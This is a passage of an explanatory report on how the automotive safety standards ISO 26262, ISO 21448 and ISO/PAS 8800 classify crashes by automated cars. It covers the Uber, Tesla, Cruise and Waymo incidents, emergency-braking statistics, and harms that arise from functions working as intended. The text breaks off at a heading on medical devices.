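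Suppose a neural network, a program that has learned from examples, fails to detect a cyclist. A hardware fault may have corrupted one of the numbers stored in the network. A programmer may have made a mistake in the code that prepares the camera images. Or the hardware and code may both be working, but the network learned from too few pictures of cyclists in the rain. ISO's stated scope for the specification covers all three causes, as random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies. The specification also has a clause on data, with requirements and a safety analysis for datasets, so engineers have an occasion to ask whether the training pictures include enough cyclists.

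ISO/PAS 8800 applies more widely than ISO 21448 in one respect, because it also covers AI that does not perceive the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of another example, a program that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. The paper applies ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. Conventional software that prepares data for the AI model stays under ISO 26262, even when it is part of the AI system.

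Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers do it for the whole vehicle, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 or a more specific standard, and then assign safety requirements to the AI. If they miss a hazard, they are unlikely to derive a requirement for the AI from it.

Assigning those requirements is difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. This has not happened for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but need a person ready to take over. For example, an emergency braking camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about a billion of them in a million kilometres at 100 km/h. Engineers cannot work out how many pictures the network may misread from the target of one false stop in that distance alone,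 because most single errors have no effect on the brakes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose working backwards from a dangerous movement of the car to the patterns of errors that would cause it, and then setting an upper limit on how often each pattern may occur.

Large language models fit the specification less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people value. The paper also singles out latency as a problem, because a correct answer may come too late to be useful in a moving car.

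ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, just over a year after publishing it. A series of full standards is to follow. The register entries for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, date from 7 October 2026. Work on a technical report with automotive examples began in June, according to the entry for DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

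ISO's registered entry for the second edition of ISO 21448 has so far kept the first edition's scope statement, including its two kinds of insufficiency. The new AI series may move away from such divisions. Its scope refers to undesired behaviour "due to AI errors", whereas the 2024 text lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. If Part 1 defines "AI error" broadly enough to include all three, engineers could describe a missed cyclist without first deciding whether the network had malfunctioned or was not good enough.

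## What do automated driving crashes without faulty parts show?

Official crash records can be used to test these definitions, because they show what some automated cars detected, what the cars did next and whether anything in them had broken. The fullest records are American. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why accidents happened and makes recommendations, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can require recalls.

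### Road users the design did not cover

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 108 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). According to the NTSB, the system tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

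| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
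| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known direction. Whenever a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

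Uber had also chosen to delay braking for one second in an emergency because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, as in case A. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the human operator time to take over. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the system sounded a warning and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

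Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 41 metres, less than half the distance available when the radar first detected her.

Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure. The NTSB criticised the system's design, including its rule against braking hard when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with that brake active avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

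Uber made no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, much as the engineers in case B forgot cyclists, but it chose the one-second pause deliberately. ISO 21448 can treat both as insufficiencies of specification, whether or not they were intended. Under ISO 26262, they count as malfunctions if "design intent" means the aim of not running people over, but not if it means the rules Uber chose, which the car followed.

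An earlier crash raises the question of how much a manufacturer may leave to the driver. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car was travelling at 74 mph, with Tesla's Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. It went under the trailer, and the impact sheared off its roof and killed its driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's systems never detected the lorry, so they did not brake or warn him. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

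The NTSB found no mechanical failure and concluded that the system had not been designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) gives the technical reasons. The car's emergency brake worked only if the camera and the radar agreed on a target. The camera's software relied on a large collection of images of the backs of vehicles, and the designers intended the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a trailer. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked said that they had designed their emergency brakes to brake for crossing traffic.

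Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. The software did not limit it to those roads. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention. It also found that the car's design contributed to the crash by allowing this inattention.

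The design was arguably insufficient, because under ISO 21448 it should also deal with foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a driver will stop watching the road after the car has steered itself for half an hour. The opposing argument is that nothing was insufficient, because Tesla offered a system for following traffic and left everything else to an attentive driver. That argument is weaker, since the car had measured how rarely this driver touched the wheel.

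### Stopping and moving at the wrong time

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its designers often have it stop for safety when the software cannot handle a situation. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Koopman and Widen point out that such interference often involves no dangerous movement. A car that stops to avoid a crash may hold up a fire engine. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured anyone, but they delayed and distracted emergency crews.

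Suppose a stationary robotaxi delays a fire engine and somebody dies in a burning house several streets away. The car behaved as its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers the death only if standing still counts as "hazardous behaviour", a term the standard doesn't define. If it does, the specification was arguably insufficient because it required the car to stop without providing for emergency scenes. A stricter reader could argue that the specification was sufficient because stopping reduced the risk of a collision, which was its purpose.

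Moving out of the way can be worse. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, programmed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in the lane next to a Cruise car hit a woman at 21.7 mph and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, based on investigations that Cruise commissioned.

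The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car sent no braking command for another half second. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for 30 metres if her body had not made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement.

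The software had classified the impact as a side collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's location wrong. Yet Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that engineers have to account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects in implementation.

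Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) supports a different classification, because it describes pulling over as "not the desired post-collision response" in such cases. Taken literally, this means the dragging departed from the design intent. But Cruise wrote this after the accident. If nobody at Cruise had considered a person trapped under the car, the only earlier intent was the general one of not making a collision worse.

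Before either collision, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as the woman walked across its lane in a crosswalk. It did so because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman still considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rule on how drivers should approach pedestrians in crosswalks.

Road testing alone would probably not have revealed the problem with pulling over. Cruise estimated that a similar collision could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the same reasoning as for false stops, a test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision.

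Waymo, another robotaxi company, had trouble at stopped school buses with a feature for keeping its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Drivers must not pass a stopped school bus while its red lights are flashing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars waiting or slowing down for a school bus then calculated that they were obstructing it and drove on.

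Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the school bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo corrected the software in November and issued a recall in December.

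This looks like a departure from design intent, since Waymo wanted its cars to wait and a software change stopped some of them from doing so. But the designers had also given the car two sensible aims that could conflict, stopping for the bus and not obstructing it, and the correction prevents the second aim from taking priority over the first. Seen this way, the specification was insufficient because it did not rank the two aims properly.

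The correction did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

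In the January case, the car appears to have followed its design by stopping, sending a question to the assistant and acting on the answer. Whether the system failed depends on whether the system includes the assistant. Koopman and Widen take the "item" in ISO 26262 to be the vehicle and the infrastructure that supports its operation, but accept that the standard allows other interpretations. One could also blame the car's perception, since the car needed help to recognise a school bus with its signals on.

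### Floods, roadworks and a child

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed, so better sensors would not necessarily have prevented the event. That day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a permanent remedy. A recall followed in May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping and doesn't mention a broken part.

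At roadworks, too, a car can drive into one danger because it is avoiding another. On six occasions in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

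Waymo began updating the software in June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways. The department said that three had entered construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car controlling traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police used hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

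A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 may have involved no shortcoming. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, according to School Bus Fleet. The braking may have been as good as possible, but the speed is harder to judge. Once braking starts, a car decelerating at 7 metres per second squared needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph. If the makers should have specified a lower speed beside parked cars near a school, the specification was insufficient. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

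### Classifying the events

A crash with an articulated bus comes closest to a component fault. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that tracked the front half of the bus and hit the back half, which it had ignored. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* attributes the risk to software that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles would move. The sensors had detected the back half, so an engineer could call the logic that discarded it a software fault. But if the designers had not provided for vehicles that bend in the middle, the software may have correctly followed an insufficient specification.

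The table gives the more convincing classification first.

| Event | Classification | Also defensible | The choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Functional insufficiency | Departure from design intent | Whether intent means Uber's rules or the aim of protecting pedestrians |
| Williston, 2016 | Functional insufficiency | None | Whether Tesla could leave crossing traffic to the driver |
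| Articulated bus | Functional insufficiency | Component fault | Whether the software or its specification was wrong |
| Pedestrian dragging, 2023 | Functional insufficiency | Departure from design intent | Whether Cruise had any intent for a person under the car |
| Emergency services in San Francisco | Functional insufficiency | None | Whether blocking a road counts as hazardous behaviour |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Departure from design intent | Functional insufficiency | Whether the software change or the ranking of aims was to blame |
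| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Departure from design intent | None, or functional insufficiency | Whether the system includes the remote assistant, and whether the car should have needed one |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Functional insufficiency | Departure from design intent | Whether Waymo had meant the car to stop |
| Freeway construction zones, 2026 | Functional insufficiency | Departure from design intent | Whether Waymo had meant construction zones to take priority |
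| Child in Santa Monica, 2026 | None | Functional insufficiency | Whether 17 mph was too fast |

These choices determine whether engineers who foresee a danger handle it under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If they classify it as neither a departure from design intent nor a functional insufficiency, they do no further work on it under either standard.

The crash in every row of the table can defensibly be classified as a functional insufficiency. This is partly due to hindsight, because after an accident someone can nearly always describe a specification that would have prevented it.

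### Unreasonable risk in US law

US defect law does not require any of these distinctions. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA acts when it finds that a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has "a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety". The federal standards mainly concern conventional equipment, so the second ground matters more for automated driving. NHTSA looks for a behaviour, a design flaw or some other issue that it can link to a pattern of losses.

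The recall forms include a space for the cause of the defect, which Cruise marked "not reported" after the dragging and Waymo left blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. Both companies described the unwanted behaviour elsewhere on the form, which was enough for a recall. They also estimated that 100% of the recalled units had the defect. Cruise's software was therefore defective in law, although Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Waymo recalled its cars over their behaviour around school buses even though there had been no collisions, and a feature designed to roll through stop signs also led to a recall.

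NHTSA's earlier treatment of Autopilot was closer to ISO 26262. It closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 after finding no defect and no incident "in which the systems did not perform as designed". It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Seven years later, NHTSA reached a different conclusion about Autopilot in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers an analysis of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

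NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, Tesla had already recalled all its cars with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA had far more evidence by then, since its first investigation covered 43,781 cars and the later one about two million. It also gave weight in 2024 to whether the design suited the people who would use it, whereas in 2017 it had emphasized whether the system performed as designed.

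Defect law can therefore cover harm that ISO 26262's definition of a hazard leaves out. But it usually acts after a pattern has appeared on the road, whereas a hazard analysis is supposed to find the danger before the first car is sold. The Tempe car was a prototype, and the NTSB criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving systems. It recommended that NHTSA require companies that want to test such cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. Defect law is also difficult to apply to delayed fire engines, because a blocked street is hard to link to a particular injury.

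### Why these cases cannot give frequencies

These events don't show how common each class is. They became known because somebody died, a company filed a recall or officials complained, and they were selected because no broken part was the reported cause. Selecting recalls for leaking brakes would give the opposite impression. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies involved, since Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis and Waymo wrote its own recall reports.

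Even with a complete list of incidents, calculating an incident rate requires a record of how often cars met each situation. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. For the school-bus recall, a count of how often they came to a stopped school bus would be more useful.

Case D, in which a car brakes correctly for a child and the car behind runs into it, may be especially easy to miss. The NTSB reports that Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Some of the Uber cars may have been braking correctly for something ahead, but a count of who hit whom cannot show how many.

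## Is a harmful function that works as intended "insufficient"?

ISO 21448 may already cover case D, in which the brake correctly stops the car for a child and the driver behind breaks a wrist. The argument rests on the standard's term "insufficiency of specification":

1. A specification is insufficient if it contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs.
2. The brake's specification tells the car to stop hard for a child whatever is behind it, so it contributes to the hard stop.
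3. Stopping hard in front of a close follower is hazardous behaviour.
4. The specification is therefore insufficient, and ISO 21448 covers the danger to the driver behind.

If this works, a manufacturer cannot leave case D out of its analysis just because the brake did its job.

### Checking the steps

The first step follows the standard's wording, which Putze and colleagues quote as "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to" hazardous behaviour. "Possibly" implies that even a complete specification can be insufficient. The "contributing" condition is easy to satisfy, since most accidents have several causes.

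The second step also holds. The child running into the road is the triggering condition because that initiates the system's reaction. The term is odd for someone the car saves, but the definition allows it. The car behind belongs to the part of the scenario in which a hard stop can injure somebody, and it doesn't initiate anything.

The third step is the weakest, because "hazardous behaviour" has no definition. In case D, the driver behind sees the same movement as in ISO's example, where the system brakes for a road sign it has misclassified as a car. If the standard judges behaviour by how the vehicle moves, both stops are hazardous. But the stop for the road sign could also be considered hazardous only because the car had no reason to make it. Putze and colleagues propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The third step would hold under that definition,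 but the committee has not adopted it.

Their example of falling ice gives the argument some support. The car swerves in response to the ice and endangers a vehicle in the next lane, and they blame the specification. This shows that a response to one danger can be hazardous to somebody else. However, they describe the specified manoeuvre as inadequate, and do not say what they would call it if it were the best one available.

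The conclusion would also make every car's specification insufficient, since any specification that lets a car move will contribute to some hazard. The alternative is a narrow reading, in which a specification is insufficient only if it falls short of what the makers should have asked for. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "insufficient" and probably to what the committee meant, since the standard's introduction is about poor perception and unexpected decisions.

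The two readings often give the same answer. If the car could have protected both people by braking earlier and more gently, its specification was insufficient on either reading. The readings differ on case D only if the hard stop was the best response available. The broad reading follows the definition more literally, but a manufacturer could defend the narrow one in good faith.

### Objections to the broad reading

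One objection is that the label comes too late to help engineers discover the danger. They can call the specification insufficient only after they have recognised that the hard stop is dangerous.

The same is true of hazards that everybody agrees ISO 21448 covers. To say that a camera's trouble with low sun contributes to hazardous behaviour, analysts must first consider what the car will do when the camera fails to detect a pedestrian. Under the standard, analysts identify hazardous behaviour first and then look for its causes, so they do not rely on the label "insufficient" to find hazards.

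This reply only partly succeeds. Analysts who have written down "the car brakes hard without reason" will search for causes such as road signs and plastic bags, but not children, because a child is a good reason to brake. To find case D, they would have to write down "the car brakes hard", which the broad reading permits but doesn't prompt.

Another objection is that the risk in case D may be reasonable. ISO 21448 aims at the absence of unreasonable risk, and it takes its definition of that term from ISO 26262. Koopman and Widen quote the definition as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". If society accepts an occasional rear-end collision in exchange for saving children, the risk is reasonable and ISO 21448 does not aim to eliminate it.

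But the hard stop is excluded only at the end of the analysis, after somebody has estimated its risk and compared it with an acceptance criterion. The manufacturer also cannot simply offset injuries to drivers against the children saved, because known scenarios must not pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The objection therefore shows that ISO 21448 may permit the hard stop, not that the standard doesn't cover it.

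The definition of harm is a firmer limit, because ISO 21448, like ISO 26262, covers only harm to people. The broken wrist counts, as would a death in a fire that a blocked fire engine could not reach, but a crushed bumper or a polluted river does not, however broadly one reads "insufficient". Putze and colleagues think the committee should have explained why it adopted this definition from functional safety when Guide 51 offers a wider one.

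A hazard under ISO 21448 must come from hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level". Critics can argue that this limits the analysis to one car at a time, so it misses harm that many cars cause together. Koopman and Widen describe the standard's emphasis similarly. In their view, it assumes that losses will mainly be crashes, caused by limited sensors, poor driving behaviour or gaps in the specification.

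The best reply is that "at the vehicle level" distinguishes the whole car from its parts and does not limit how far away the victim may be. An acceptance criterion can also be an accident rate for a whole fleet. This reply is persuasive when an identifiable action by a car, such as stopping in front of a fire station, leads to the harm, but much less so when every car behaves well and the harm appears only in the totals.

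Koopman and Widen object to stretching definitions in general. A company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and they argue that a standard "should say what it means" without outside guidance. An assessor could still insist on the broad reading, but the company could point to the ordinary meaning of "insufficient", and the definitions would not clearly rule out its reading.

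### How often do other cars hit a car with an emergency brake?

Crash statistics give some idea of how much the choice of reading matters in case D. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014. It compared crashes per insured vehicle year between cars with optional safety systems and the same models without them. It also compared two Volvo models that had low-speed braking as standard with similar cars from other makers.

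| System | Car hits the vehicle ahead | Vehicle behind hits the car |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning only | 27% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Automatic braking at up to 19 mph, without warning | 43% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Warning and automatic braking at higher speeds | 50% fewer | 20% more |

The last row is what one would expect if case D were common. The brake halved the crashes it was meant to prevent, and drivers behind ran into the car more often. But buyers who paid extra for the system may have driven differently from those who did not. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (2018), a later study by Cicchino, mentions this limitation. It found 43% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead and 64% fewer such crashes with injuries, but did not measure how often other vehicles hit the cars from behind.

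The 20% increase does not appear in newer data from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) covers small SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023. Per mile driven, those with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 6% less often (95% confidence interval 1% to 10%). A version of the analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave an interval for the second figure from a 3% increase to a 14% reduction, so the true effect could be zero. PARTS also cites a study of pickups that found fewer collisions from behind.

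Even a small percentage change in how often vehicles are hit from behind matters, because this was the more common crash. In the PARTS data, vehicles without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead about 22 times in 100 million miles and were hit from behind about 44 times. Halving the frontal crashes would prevent about 11. A 20% rise in crashes from behind would add about 9, whereas a 6% fall would prevent about 3 more. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different vehicles, and it ignores how badly people were hurt.

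The common way of evaluating emergency brakes cannot detect this problem. Researchers often don't know how far each car has driven, so they compare the crashes in which it hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another vehicle hit it from behind, assuming the brake doesn't affect the second kind. If a brake halves the first kind but raises the second by 20%, the ratio between them falls to 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42, of what it was. The researchers would then report that the brake cut the first kind by 58% rather than 50%, because the extra collisions from behind lower the ratio.

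PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses this comparison as its main method and reports 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 55% fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries. The mileage study was done partly to check the assumption, and its results suggest that the assumption introduces little error for these newer vehicles.

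None of these studies measures case D. They count every collision from behind, including those at red lights, and PARTS has no record of whether the emergency brake was switched on. Some drivers may have been hurt because the car ahead braked correctly, but the total would still fall if more drivers avoided a crash because a warning led the driver ahead to brake earlier.

The risk also depends on whether the following cars have automatic emergency braking. Red-light cameras cause a similar problem, because drivers stop suddenly to avoid a fine and others run into them. *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that automatic emergency braking in the following cars reduces this side effect. The same hard stop should therefore injure fewer people as more cars get the technology.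 On the broad reading, engineers have a reason to keep checking this, while on the narrow reading they need not keep checking once they have decided that the hard stop is the best response to the child.

### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars pass through all-way stop junctions without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes the function as "designed to" do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if the driver had enabled it, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop.

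Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function. The company reported the function as a safety defect, although it knew of no collisions or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" because the car only continued if it had a clear view and no cars or pedestrians were present (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The absence of known collisions is weak evidence either way. By the same statistics as for false braking, a million rolling stops without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about three per million stops. Tesla's report doesn't give the number of rolling stops.

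Musk's defence of this function depends on the car detecting everybody at the junction. If the car misses a cyclist and rolls into her, its limited perception is a performance insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers on any reading, even though Tesla intended the car to roll through. A full stop would have given the car and its driver more time to notice her. An analyst who asked what happens when detection fails would therefore find the main danger without having to decide whether the specification was insufficient.

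When the junction really is empty, the car breaks the law but hurts nobody. ISO 21448 does not cover this case, because breaking the law is not in itself a harm.

Koopman and Widen make the example harder by supposing that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. This reverses case D, since the driver behind now benefits and people crossing the junction bear the risk. Koopman and Widen expect that many would still call the risk unreasonable, because the manufacturer has automated a violation of traffic law. The reference to society's moral concepts allows that judgement only about a risk of injury, so the violation itself is still not a hazard.

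### Harm that appears only in the totals

In another of Koopman and Widen's hypotheticals, automated driving halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 20 of them pedestrians. With automated driving, 50 die, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 10, and pedestrians' share of deaths rises from 20% to 80%.

How ISO 21448 treats this case depends on the cause, which the hypothetical doesn't specify. If the cars often fail to detect pedestrians at night, they have a performance insufficiency, and engineers can test for it. The rule about specific road users then applies directly, whether the total rises or falls.

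The cars might instead detect pedestrians correctly but pass them a little faster and closer than human drivers do, in thousands of different situations. No single scenario need look unreasonable. The rule refers to a "known scenario", and a pattern in the annual statistics is not obviously one. The manufacturer may also have chosen positive risk balance as its acceptance criterion, which means that the cars must cause less harm overall than human drivers, so a fleet that halves deaths would pass easily. Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise both relied mainly on this criterion when they presented their safety publicly.

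A manufacturer could avoid this by setting a separate limit for pedestrian deaths, which ISO 21448 would allow. But the argument that the standard requires such a limit has to treat the whole style of driving as hazardous behaviour and the specification behind it as insufficient. This again relies on the broad reading, and it also stretches the meaning of "scenario".

Even the broad reading does not cover the effect of robotaxis on public transport. Koopman and Widen point out that travelling by car is far more dangerous than by bus or train. If robotaxis are only as safe as human drivers, every passenger who switches from a train to a robotaxi adds to the expected number of deaths. Public transport may also lose revenue and cut services, which would push more people into cars.

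Safer robotaxis could make up for this, depending on where their passengers come from. Suppose that, over some large distance, human-driven cars kill 10 people for every 5 that robotaxis kill and every 1 that public transport kills. These figures are invented. If a share s of robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken public transport and the rest would have gone by car, the change in deaths is

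s × (5 − 1) + (1 − s) × (5 − 10) = 9s − 5

Deaths rise if s is more than 5/9 (about 56%). Robotaxis twice as safe as human drivers could therefore still make travel in a city more dangerous.

This can happen without any robotaxi behaving hazardously. The cause is that people find the service attractive, perhaps because it is cheap and comfortable. When one of the cars does crash, ISO 21448 covers whatever insufficiency caused the crash, but not why so many people were travelling by car. The standard comes closest to covering this with an acceptance criterion that requires a new system to be at least as safe as what it replaces, which for a former train passenger would be the train. But under the standard, analysts set such a criterion only after they have found a hazardous behaviour, and there isn't one here.

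It would also be hard to hold a braking engineer responsible for the effect of fares on train travel. Koopman and Widen accept that a full analysis of how automated cars affect the systems around them is usually beyond a design team's scope and resources. They suggest giving the team rules instead, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, or avoiding a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Such rules would help with blocked streets but would do little to prevent a shift away from public transport, which is a matter for transport policy.

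Saberi and colleagues raised a related problem in *Beyond SOTIF* (2020), before ISO 21448 was finished. They questioned whether ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were sufficient for emergent behaviour that results from unintended functionality, according to a summary by Putze and colleagues. Emergent behaviour arises when parts or systems interact, even if none of them shows it alone. For example, each car in a line might brake slightly harder than the one ahead, until a gentle slowdown at the front becomes an emergency stop at the back.

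This criticism concerns behaviour that nobody asked for, so it does not directly apply to case D, where the makers intended the hard stop. The final text can cover some unrequested behaviour because it includes incomplete specifications. One can call each car's specification incomplete because it did not prevent the build-up of braking, but an analyst who studies one car at a time may never see that build-up.

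The table applies ISO 21448's current wording to each example. "By stretching" means the harm counts only if one reads "insufficient", "scenario" or "hazardous behaviour" more broadly than a manufacturer must.

| Example | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Case D, if gentler braking could have protected both people | Plainly | A better specification was available |
| Case D, if the hard stop was the best response | By stretching | The best available specification must count as insufficient |
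| Case D, if the collision only dents a bumper | No | Harm means injury to persons |
| Rolling stop, with a cyclist the car does not detect | Plainly | Limited perception is a performance insufficiency |
| Rolling stop at an empty junction | No | The car breaks the law but injures nobody |
| Pedestrian deaths double because sensors miss people | Plainly | Limited perception again, with a risk to specific road users |
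| Pedestrian deaths double through slightly riskier driving everywhere | By stretching | A statistical pattern must count as a known scenario |
| Braking that builds up along a line of cars | By stretching | Each car's specification must count as incomplete |
| Robotaxis draw passengers from public transport | No | No car behaves hazardously |

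## How does ISO 14971 treat medical devices that harm in normal use?

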